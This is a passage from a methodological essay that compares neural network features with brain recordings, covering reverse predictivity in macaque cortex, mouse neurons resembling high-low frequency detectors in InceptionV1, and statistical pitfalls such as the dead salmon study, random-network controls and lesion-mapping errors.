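The loss in brain correlation is unsurprising because the researchers chose the features for that correlation. Accuracy on the five question-answering benchmarks is more informative, but the effect there comes from one model and mostly from one benchmark. On OmniBench, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 61.3% to 51.7%, compared with a drop of about half a percentage point for the control features. OmniBench accounts for 52 of the 67 extra errors across the five benchmarks, and on the other four the extra loss was under half a percentage point.

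The controls were also less active than the brain-matched features on single tokens, where the removal takes place, so removing the brain-matched features may do more damage simply because it removes more activity. The matching failed outright for two of the seven networks. Zhang and colleagues left those two out of their main measure of brain correlation but included all 98 features in the accuracy test.

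They also paired brain-matched features from different models and found average correlations of 0.51 to 0.53. None of 30 random sets of features reached this, and shifting one model's activity in time reduced the correlation to less than a tenth. But features chosen from two models because they track the same brain response will tend to track each other. A better control would choose features in both models that track something other than the brain, such as the soundtrack's loudness.

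Zhang and colleagues then used the brain's organisation to change the models. They added seven small trainable modules, one per brain network, and first trained each on questions about the scenes that had most engaged its network. These modules raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points more than randomly initialised ones. But the randomly initialised modules did not receive the first round of training, so the benefit may come from the extra training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking it by training modules on the same questions grouped differently.

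### Whether brain data can choose between decompositions

An overall brain score can't identify the right decomposition. Take two units, x₁ and x₂, and replace them with two mixtures:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂) ÷ √2

z₂ = (x₁ − x₂) ÷ √2

If a voxel follows x₁ exactly, (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2 also predicts it exactly. The squared regression weights sum to 1 in both cases, and ridge regression penalises only that sum, so it makes the same predictions from either pair. This is true of any rotation of a layer's units, so a decomposition into meaningless mixtures can score exactly as well as one that separates the model's real parts.

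Limiting each voxel to one or a few features does make the choice of decomposition matter, because x₁ alone predicts this voxel perfectly and neither mixture does. But this test favors the decomposition that best matches the voxel. If a voxel responded equally to animals in general and to dogs, the merged feature from the earlier example would match it best, even though the model represents the two separately.

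The lack of a match is also weak evidence against a feature. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features between the Human Brain and Language Models* fits one set of features to both the brain and the language model, then labels each feature as shared or specific to one of them. Features for colloquial expressions tended to be specific to the language model, but they could still be real parts of it.

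So far, the matches mostly show that broad features predict broad signals. To find out whether they can show more, researchers need a model whose parts they already know. They could train a language model to pass its information through labelled channels, such as one for animals and one for places, then rotate that layer so that the channels no longer line up with single units. They could then compare how well the true channels, autoencoders of several sizes, principal components and random rotations predict brain responses. Each method would get the same number of features per voxel, matched for how often they are active. Researchers would choose the features using some stories and test them on others.

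A brain match would be evidence about a model's parts if the true channels reliably ranked first, but not if the broadest features ranked first whether or not they were the true ones. In ordinary models, where nobody knows the true parts, researchers could rank the same candidates by how well a feature's label predicts the change in output when that feature is altered, then check whether the brain data produce the same ranking.

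## Vision models compared with neurons recorded in monkeys and mice

A voxel usually covers too many neurons to match one precise feature of a model, so finer comparisons need recordings from single neurons or small clusters. Most such recordings come from animals, and most of the comparisons are about vision.

### Why the finest comparisons use animals

Recording from single neurons usually requires opening the skull. Surgeons implant electrodes in people only for medical reasons, such as epilepsy, so the patient's treatment determines where the electrodes go and how long they stay. With animals, researchers can choose the brain region, show thousands of images and record from the same neurons again the next day.

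Researchers can also run experiments in animals that would be hard to run in people. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* describes how researchers trained animals and a neural network to recognise the same objects and found that both reorganised in similar ways. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) used a model to guide electrical stimulation that steered monkeys' visual behaviour.

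Monkeys and mice have no language, so recordings from their neurons cannot be used to test claims about how a language model handles grammar or word meaning. Even for vision, any conclusion about the human brain depends on how similar the animals are to humans.

There is good evidence that macaque vision is similar to human vision. Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, compared how accurately two monkeys and a group of people recognised the objects in 40 images. Accuracy across images had a correlation of 0.79 between the species, so both mostly struggled with the same images. Conwell et al. (2024), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, used the same 1,000 images with four people and six macaques, and found similar patterns in how models predicted activity in the two species' visual areas. Mice are a weaker guide to human vision because their visual cortex is organised differently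 in important ways.

Any animal that sees, not just humans, could serve as an independent reference for testing a claim about an image model. But the argument for using the human brain relied on it being the only system known to have language, whereas many species recognise objects, possibly by different methods. Researchers therefore have to justify expecting an image model to resemble a particular species.

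### Predicting in both directions

Encoding models work forward, from a model's units to the brain. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto added the opposite test, which they call reverse predictivity, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. This test predicts each unit from the neurons:

unit = v₁ × neuron 1 + v₂ × neuron 2 + …

*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference abstract, describes the recordings, which come from 288 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. The monkeys saw 1,320 realistic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces, and did 45 tasks, one for each pair of objects. Eighty people provided data for comparison. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers also used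 300 images that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings, schematic shapes or artistic variations.

Muzellec and Kar found that vision models predicted the activity of monkey neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' units less well. This asymmetry appeared in four quite different models, from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to a vision transformer. It did not appear when they used one monkey's neurons to predict the other's.

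Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that changes such as making a model larger or training it for a single task improved forward prediction but made reverse prediction worse. A model could therefore rank higher on forward scores while becoming less like the brain in other respects.

### A model with everything the brain has, and more

An invented example shows how the two directions can give different results. The brain has two neurons, one that distinguishes animals from vehicles and one that distinguishes large objects from small ones. The model has a unit for each of these distinctions and a third unit that responds to grass.

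| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird against the sky | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plane against the sky | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Car on grass | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose thousands of other images repeat these four patterns. Forward prediction is then perfect, because unit 1 exactly predicts neuron A and unit 2 exactly predicts neuron B. The regression gives unit 3 a weight of zero, so the extra unit doesn't lower the model's score.

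In reverse, the neurons predict units 1 and 2 exactly but cannot predict unit 3. Multiplying neuron A by unit 3 for each image and summing gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and doing the same with neuron B gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The best weights are therefore both zero, and the regression explains none of unit 3's variance. The average reverse score is (100% + 100% + 0%) ÷ 3, or about 67%.

York University quotes Kar as concluding that AI systems solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use. The asymmetry alone doesn't establish this, because the model may not use its extra units. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the poorly predicted units and see whether the model still recognises the objects. A description such as "unit 3 responds to grass" can also be correct even if the reverse score is low.

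### What else changes a reverse score

The average depends on how many units share the same information. If the model had seven more copies of the grass unit, the reverse score would fall from 67% to 20%, even though the copies would add no new information. If the model had only unit 1, the reverse score would be 100%, but the model would no longer predict neuron B.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, raised the reverse score by changing how a model was trained. They added a penalty that pushed the variation in one layer's activity into fewer dimensions, then compared that layer with recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex. The variance in the model's units that the neurons explained rose from 12% to 29%. The researchers also report a combined score:

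combined = 2 × forward × reverse ÷ (forward + reverse)

It rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but these figures imply a drop from roughly 60% to 33%.

The combined score also kept improving after the spread of the model's activity passed the value earlier work reported for visual cortex. So the model probably became easier to predict partly because it became simpler. Greater similarity to the brain was probably at most part of the reason.

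Alternatively, the missing features may be in neurons that nobody recorded. If the electrodes had missed neuron B, unit 2 would have seemed to have no match in the brain. The comparison between monkeys is the main safeguard against this error, since each monkey's recorded sites are also a small sample. If small samples were the whole problem, one monkey's sites should have predicted another's badly too.

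That safeguard is incomplete because researchers often select neurons more strictly than model units. Kostousov and colleagues, for example, kept only recording sites with a reliability above 0.7 but averaged over all the units in their layer. Samples from two monkeys could then omit the same kinds of neurons. Researchers could check this by leaving out model units whose responses hardly vary across the images.

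The regression can also fail between networks that process images in much the same way. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of one network from different random starting points (*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*). A linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's almost perfectly before the activation function, which squashes negative values towards zero, but only moderately well after it in the middle layers.

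For example, suppose a unit in one network has the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four images, and a unit in another network has 2, 1, −1 and −2. A straight line predicts either unit's values exactly from the other's. With negative values set to zero, the units have the values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0, 0, and a straight line explains only 67% of the variance. Adding more units can restore the lost accuracy, so a forward regression from thousands of units has an advantage over a reverse regression from a few hundred recording sites.

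Thobani and colleagues propose first finding the strictest kind of mapping that still works well between animals, then using it in both directions between the model and the brain. This makes the variation between animals the standard, so a model isn't expected to resemble a monkey more closely than another monkey does.

The result also depends on what the monkey is doing. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from two monkeys while they either passively viewed the 1,320 images or did the object task. Across 38 models, forward prediction was better during passive viewing. Fide and colleagues write that reverse prediction was also better, but their test found no significant difference (p = 0.577). In both directions, the drop during the task was larger for activity 170–200 milliseconds after an image appeared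 than at 70–100 milliseconds. A model might therefore match the brain's first response to an image but not its later activity.

### Which units predict behaviour

Muzellec and Kar also compared the 10% of units that matched the brain best with the 10% that matched it worst. The best-matched units predicted more accurately how well people and monkeys did on the object tasks. The same was true of monkey neurons that the other monkey's neurons predicted well.

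This makes the brain match more useful, but is partly to be expected. Neurons in inferior temporal cortex carry a lot of information about objects, so units they predict well probably do too. In the invented example, unit 1 helps tell a bird from a plane, while the grass unit doesn't. A stricter test would compare well-matched and badly matched units that distinguish the objects equally well, then see which group better predicts the particular images people get wrong.

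Muzellec and colleagues used behaviour to directly test attribution methods, which are interpretability methods that score each pixel of an image by how much it contributes to a model's answer. They applied 12 of these methods to 11 models and found that the choice of method changed the maps of pixel scores far more than retraining the model did. Researchers therefore need a way to choose between the methods.

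The test keeps only the pixels with the highest scores and hides the rest. If those pixels are the ones that matter, the images that are harder to recognise when intact should also be harder to recognise when masked. In comparisons between models, the Noise Tunnel Saliency method had the highest average correlation, at 0.73, and Deconvolution had the lowest, at 0.66.

The researchers then compared a model's accuracy on masked images with the monkeys' accuracy on the intact ones. The model agreed with the monkeys more closely when the masks came from the better method (p = 0.019). Those masks also improved the model's agreement with object judgements that the researchers decoded from the monkeys' neurons (p = 0.017).

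This is a real outside test, but it favours maps that highlight what matters to primates. A method that outlined the main object in every image, whatever the model, might do well without explaining any model's decisions. Scrambling the model's weights would reveal this problem, because the method's maps would hardly change.

### An unexpected feature in an image model

Reverse predictivity gives a verdict on a whole population of units. A comparison can also start from one feature that researchers already understand well.

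*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers found these units unexpectedly while cataloguing the network's early layers. Each unit responds when one side of a small image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred. A typical example is the edge between a hummingbird's feathers and an out-of-focus background. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes rapidly from one point to the next.

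The researchers generated images that excited each unit by starting from random noise and changing the pixels to increase the unit's activity. They also generated sets of images that differed from each other, to see whether the unit responded to anything else, and looked at the photographs that excited it most. They then made artificial patterns with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and varied the angle and the contrast between the two sides. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together these ranges covered the full circle.

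The weights showed that the network builds these detectors mostly from two groups of units, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. A detector receives positive weights from the fine group on one side of the patch and negative weights on the other. The weights from the coarse group have the opposite signs.

Eight of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to the detectors help to find boundaries. The detectors also respond to changes within a single object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

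The researchers found similar units in three other networks, all at 29–33% of the network's depth. They speculated that natural vision might also commonly use frequency this way, but did not say which animals or neurons should show it.

### Twenty images for one neuron

Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found a related preference in mice. They recorded from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, in four steps:

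1. They showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, they trained a group of neural networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They call the result a digital twin.
3. They used the twin to generate the image that should excite a neuron most. They then generated 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible but kept the predicted response to at least 85% of the maximum.
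4. The next day, they showed the generated images to the same neurons.

Ordinary photographs would have been a poor substitute. The researchers ran 41 million patches of natural images through the twin, and only 0.006% reached the 85% level.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced an average of 75% of the response to the neuron's best image, somewhat below the predicted 85%. As a control, the researchers also changed the best image in random directions, keeping it closer to the original than any of the varied images. These control images produced only 55% as much response as the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerated the particular changes identified with the twin better than random ones, and resemblance to the best image alone does not explain their responses to the varied images.

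For many neurons, the images had two parts. One always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any crop from a certain texture. To test this, the researchers built new images with this structure, which produced 86% as much response as the varied images. Images made entirely of the texture produced 31%. Both parts mattered, since hiding the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74%, and hiding the flexible part reduced it to 33%.

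The flexible part had finer detail in 77% of 1,200 neurons and coarser detail in about 5%. The researchers then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with different stripes. For 99.1% of the neurons, the best image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in how fine the stripes were for 39.2% of the neurons, only in their angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

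The striped images tested only the twin, so the preference for boundaries between fine and coarse detail is a prediction about the neurons that still needs to be checked in living mice. The twin is a convolutional network, like InceptionV1, and might have introduced a preference of its own. The two-part structure is probably real, because Ding and colleagues got similar varied images with a different network design and living neurons responded to the two-part images.

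### How close the match is

Ding and colleagues write that the neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. They base this comparison on published descriptions of the artificial units. The two kinds of detector also differ in several ways.

| | InceptionV1 units | Mouse neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One layer, a third of the way through | First visual area of the cortex |
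| How common | 15 units | Finer detail in the flexible part in 77% of 1,200 neurons |
| Side with fine detail | Fine textures in general | Usually any crop from one preferred texture |
| Side with coarse detail | Coarse textures in general | Usually one fixed pattern |
| How it arises | Known from the weights | Unknown |
| Link to boundaries | Connections to boundary units | Images that excite the digital twin |

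The mouse wiring gives only a hint about how the neurons get their preference. Ding and colleagues used a detailed map of one mouse's brain to examine 706 connected pairs of neurons. They scored how varied each neuron's preferred images were, on a scale where 0 and 1 correspond to two classical types of visual neuron. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending one, compared with 0.14 for neighbouring pairs without a connection. This fits the idea that neurons build flexible preferences from simpler ones, but the difference between connected and unconnected pairs is small and does not show how a neuron comes to have two parts.

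Units in a vision model and regions of the human brain can both be called category-selective and still respond differently. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* compared model units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, with human brain regions that do the same. The units lacked the regions' stable response profiles and were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the regions' activity.

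The mouse result makes it more likely that detecting changes in frequency is generally useful for seeing, rather than a quirk of networks trained on photographs. It adds little to the claim that the 15 units detect these changes, because the weights and the artificial patterns had already established that.

The strength of the evidence from a match between a model unit and a mouse neuron depends on how many other features researchers could have matched. Interpretability researchers have described many units in image models, and some would probably resemble mouse neurons by chance. A stronger study would generate varied images for every unit in the InceptionV1 layer, as Ding and colleagues did for neurons, and count how many units have a counterpart in the mouse. It would then repeat the count with an untrained network as a control.

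This result is compatible with reverse predictivity. In the invented example, neuron A matches unit 1 perfectly, but the model also contains a grass unit that matches no neuron. Finding a neuron that matches one feature therefore gives little reason to expect the model's other features to have counterparts in a brain.

### Features shared by 162 models

Researchers can also check a feature against other models. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they measured how similar its activity was for every pair of photographs, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. One dimension might give high scores to animals and another to red objects.

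To find out which dimensions the models share, the researchers paired each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model and measured how similar each pair was. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its matches in all the other models, corrected for chance. The score is near 0 when similarity is at chance and 1 when every model has an identical dimension. The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically reached 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were well short of universal.

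People could usually make sense of the shared dimensions. Volunteers looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. They attributed 80% of the most shared dimensions to objects or concepts, alone or along with visual appearance.

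Some unreadable dimensions may be artifacts of the method that produced them, in which case no other model would have them. Researchers could measure how much of the pattern this explains by comparing only the dimensions that reappear when they analyse the same model again.

Models whose dimensions were more widely shared on average also predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex more accurately (a correlation of 0.74). Within each model, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted the neurons better than the other half.

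The shared half also predicted human judgements better, though neither half came close to reproducing them. People had looked at three objects and picked the odd one out. The shared half predicted 42% of their choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Neither a model's size nor its accuracy was related to how much it shared with other models, and the type of architecture had no significant effect. Among models that differed only in their training task, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on simpler visual tasks, such as removing noise from an image. Most of the models learned from similar photographs for purposes that people chose, so agreement between them is not fully independent evidence. Monkeys learned to see without those photographs or labels, which makes agreement with their neurons a better check.

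Dimensions that few models share are a problem for comparisons with other models and with monkeys. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest described the model's similarities. The loss was unrelated to how widely other models shared the dimension (a correlation of 0.01). Features with no counterpart in other models or in monkeys can therefore make up as much of a model's structure as shared ones. Interpretability researchers still have to explain these features through experiments on the model itself.

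## How dependable neuroscience's own methods are: a dead salmon and a microprocessor

The comparisons so far have used findings about brains to judge claims about models. That works only if the findings are right, and some standard neuroscience methods can produce convincing results when there is no real effect.

### Sixteen voxels in a dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. For each of 8,064 voxels, they tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest. Sixteen voxels passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

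A threshold of 0.001 means that pure noise passes one test in 1,000. With 8,064 tests, the arithmetic is:

expected false positives = 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^8,064 ≈ 99.97%

The second line assumes that the voxels are independent. In practice, researchers smooth the images, so neighbouring voxels share noise and false positives come in clumps. These clumps look more like real brain regions than scattered voxels would. Clumping also makes a count of 16 unremarkable when the expected number is eight.

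The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, each voxel would need p < 0.05 ÷ 8,064, or about 0.000006. A milder method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. For all 16 voxels to pass at 5%, the weakest would need a p-value of about 0.0001 or less (16 ÷ 8,064 × 0.05). Bennett and colleagues used this milder method and a less strict method related to Bonferroni's. Neither left any active voxels, even when they raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

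In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 347 of 490 brain-imaging papers (71%) from five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. In Science News's *Trawling the brain*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher said that "many of the published findings are unlikely to replicate". According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the salmon study won that satirical prize and changed how researchers think about correction. But older findings remain in the literature, and anyone who uses one as a reference should check how the study handled multiple tests.

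Correction doesn't prevent a related error, in which researchers select voxels because they responded strongly and then report the strength of that response from the same data. Chance variation that helped get the voxels selected also inflates the result. Researchers can avoid this by selecting voxels with one half of the data and measuring their response with the other. Bennett and colleagues accept a looser threshold for the selection then, because the second half provides the real test. A language localizer followed by a separate experiment works this way, so the salmon result gives little reason to doubt the language network.

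### Random networks that seem to have explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to AI. The counterpart of the dead fish is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects earlier results in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of such networks:

- Maps of the pixels that matter most to an image model can look sensible after someone has randomised its weights.
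- Probes can read information from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy.
- Sparse autoencoders can find features in them that people can apparently interpret.
- Searches for circuits in small random networks can return many incompatible ones.
- Causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by swapping its internal activity, can confirm algorithms in random networks too.

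The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If 4 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 5 ÷ 101, or about 0.05. If none match, p is about 0.01.

The paper demonstrates this with probes on BERT. Probes on every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomized copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn which words go with praise. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

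In a third test, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from how a small model, Pythia-160M, represented their names. The lists of numbers the model starts from, before any layer, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38. By the end of the model, the trained layers did reliably better than random ones, but most of the geographical information was there from the start.

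Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper concedes, because it shows only that training made a difference, not that the researcher's explanation is right. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off B finds that A alone gives every correct answer, and could conclude that A explains the network's output. Someone who switches off A could conclude the same about B. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based on A alone. The paper therefore recommends trying more kinds of intervention and reporting every explanation that still fits. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

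Neuroscientists have fewer such controls. They can shuffle the labels on their trials, but they can't make 100 untrained copies of a patient's brain.

### A chip with Donkey Kong transistors

Another way to test a method is to use it on something people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A complete simulation of its 3,510 transistors exists. They analysed the chip as if it were a brain, treating three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

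First they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two games. Some were necessary only for Donkey Kong, so a researcher who knew nothing about chips might have wrongly concluded that those transistors were specialized for that game.

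No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong needs a certain operation while it starts up. Removing a transistor involved in that operation would stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games, but a fourth game might need the same transistor. The experiment correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but it is a mistake to name the transistor's function after the game used to test it. Calling units in a language model "theory of mind units" could be a similar mistake, because they may really keep track of objects.

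Other methods also gave results that resembled findings from neuroscience. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of them directly controls brightness. Averaged over areas of the chip, the activity showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring which areas influence which got some connections right and missed others. A search for the main patterns across all the activity picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Jonas and Kording still concluded that none of these results came close to explaining how the chip processes information.

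The study was controversial, as Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist, objected that the chip is about as different from a brain as it could be, according to press coverage quoted by a commenter on Slashdot. Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences, including that brains work more slowly but with far more activity in parallel, that a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and that brains can reorganise after damage. They reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, so a method that fails on the chip needs some other justification before anyone trusts it on a brain.

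The reply is less convincing for lesions. Jonas and Kording themselves write that large mammalian brains have much more specialised parts than the chip, which would make a lesion more informative. A stroke also destroys a large area rather than a single element. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something as large as the whole graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, though they wouldn't call that understanding. Researchers who use human lesions as a reference mostly want to learn that rough division of labour.

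The comparison may be more worrying for language models, because every token passes through every layer, much as every program runs on the same few circuits in the chip. Someone who ablates parts of a model and tests it on three benchmarks could therefore be misled as easily as someone who lesions the chip and tests it on three games.

### Easy features dominate the measurements

Even accurate recordings can give a distorted picture of what a system computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input. One answer depended on a simple weighted sum of the inputs, and the other on a complicated combination of them. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new examples. Yet in the layer just before the output, the answer based on the weighted sum accounted for over 50% of the variance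 in activity, and the other for only about 5%.

Many methods treat variance as a sign of importance. If a brain region had the same proportions, a model that computed only the easy feature could predict 50% of the region's variance, compared with 55% for one that computed both. The first model would get 91% of the second's score without being able to do the hard task. Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of error with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether inputs that produce similar activity in one system also do so in another. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task.

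This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and partly because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, two networks could use different units to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Network 1: first only | Network 1: second only | Network 2: at least one | Network 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
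| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Network 1 adds its two units, and Network 2 subtracts its second unit from its first. Both always give the right answer. But a linear regression from one network's units explains only a third of the variance in each of the other network's units, because each network discards a distinction that the other keeps.

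This also affects the noise ceiling when researchers estimate it from other people's brains. If people compute something in different ways, that part of their activity lowers the ceiling as if it were noise. A model could then reach 100% of the ceiling and still lack an ability that every person in the study has.

Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in other kinds of network, including transformers, but we don't yet know whether brains have them. They also point out that the easy features are real and affect behaviour. A match between two systems is therefore still evidence that they share something, but it is much weaker evidence that they share the difficult part of a task, which for language probably includes how words combine.

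### Strokes follow blood vessels

Lesion evidence avoids some of these problems because it concerns what a person can no longer do. Its main weakness is that it can mislocate the function that was lost. Suppose that damage to either half of area A causes a deficit, but damage to neighbouring area B does not. The same artery supplies both areas. Four patients have damage to the first half of A and to B, four have damage to the second half of A and to B, and eight have damage elsewhere. Each half of A is damaged in only four of the eight patients with the deficit, but B is damaged in all eight and in nobody else. The standard voxel-by-voxel method would therefore rank B as the most important area. Only patients with damage to B alone could reveal the mistake, and such patients may be rare because of how the arteries are laid out.

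In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (2014), Mah, Husain and colleagues measured this error using scans of 581 strokes. They chose one voxel as the true location of an imaginary function, labelled every patient with damage there as impaired, and ran the standard analysis. They then measured how far the centre of the resulting area was from the chosen voxel. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels, and the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the branches of the arteries, so studying more patients would not correct them and would make the wrong location look more certain.

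One of their examples was picture naming, the main test in the BLUM study. They assumed that damage to either the tip of the temporal lobe or an area near the back of the lobe would impair naming. The standard analysis found an area whose centre lay in neither of these regions.

BLUM's regressions can still predict damage correctly, because tissue that died along with its neighbours is still damaged. But the regions whose damage they predict best may not be the ones that naming depends on. The top region for both of BLUM's tests was a bundle of white-matter fibres, and Mah and colleagues found that the standard method tends to misplace cortical functions in deep white matter. The ranking may therefore partly reflect blood supply.

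Mah and colleagues recommend methods that analyze damage to all voxels at once, and one such method found both areas in their naming example. Later simulations have given mixed results. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) found that two such methods made smaller errors than the standard ones. *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (2026) cites two earlier simulation studies in which the errors were about as large with either approach. Mapping symptoms onto typical patterns of stroke damage instead of single voxels reduced the error in *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*.

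Some deficits don't map to a single region. For these, researchers use scans of healthy people to find which network the damaged places normally connect to, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) explains. This method can go wrong in much the same way as BLUM. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* (2026) warns that different starting points can lead to similar networks because every map uses the same connection data. The study therefore compared its result with networks from randomly placed starting points.

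### Differences between people, and recovery

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined links between brain scans and ordinary differences in people's abilities or mental health, using three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In the main dataset, the typical correlation between brain and behavioural measures was 0.01, and the largest that held up in new participants was 0.16. With 25 people, about the usual number in brain imaging, chance alone could move a correlation by up to 0.52 in either direction, so two studies of that size could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same link.

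Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, dispute that researchers always need thousands of people when they combine many brain measures into one prediction. Marek and colleagues exempt studies of lesions, of brain activity during tasks, and of changes within the same person, because their effects are much larger. A correlation of 0.16 explains about 2.6% of the variation, a tenth of the variation that naming errors explained in BLUM's best-predicted region.

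The warning doesn't apply to most of the comparisons with language models. An encoding model fitted to eight people who each heard hours of stories relies on differences between moments in a story, so the amount of data from each person matters more than the number of people. The warning would apply, for example, if someone cited a scan study of 25 people to claim that models differ in reasoning ability for the same reason that people do.

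Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reviewed 561 analyses from 86 imaging studies of how language reorganises in the brain after a stroke. They found problems with the choice of comparison tasks, correction for multiple tests, and differences in how well people did the task. If patients find a task harder than healthy people do, their extra brain activity may reflect effort rather than language moving to a new area. *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* (2026) describes the findings in this literature as having little consistency. The best-supported finding is that surviving language areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes remain important for recovery.

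Language models damaged for these experiments have had no chance to recover, unlike BLUM's long-term patients. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by testing patients within days of a stroke, or by training the damaged model a little more before testing it, as Gromov and colleagues did after removing layers.

### Which findings can serve as a reference

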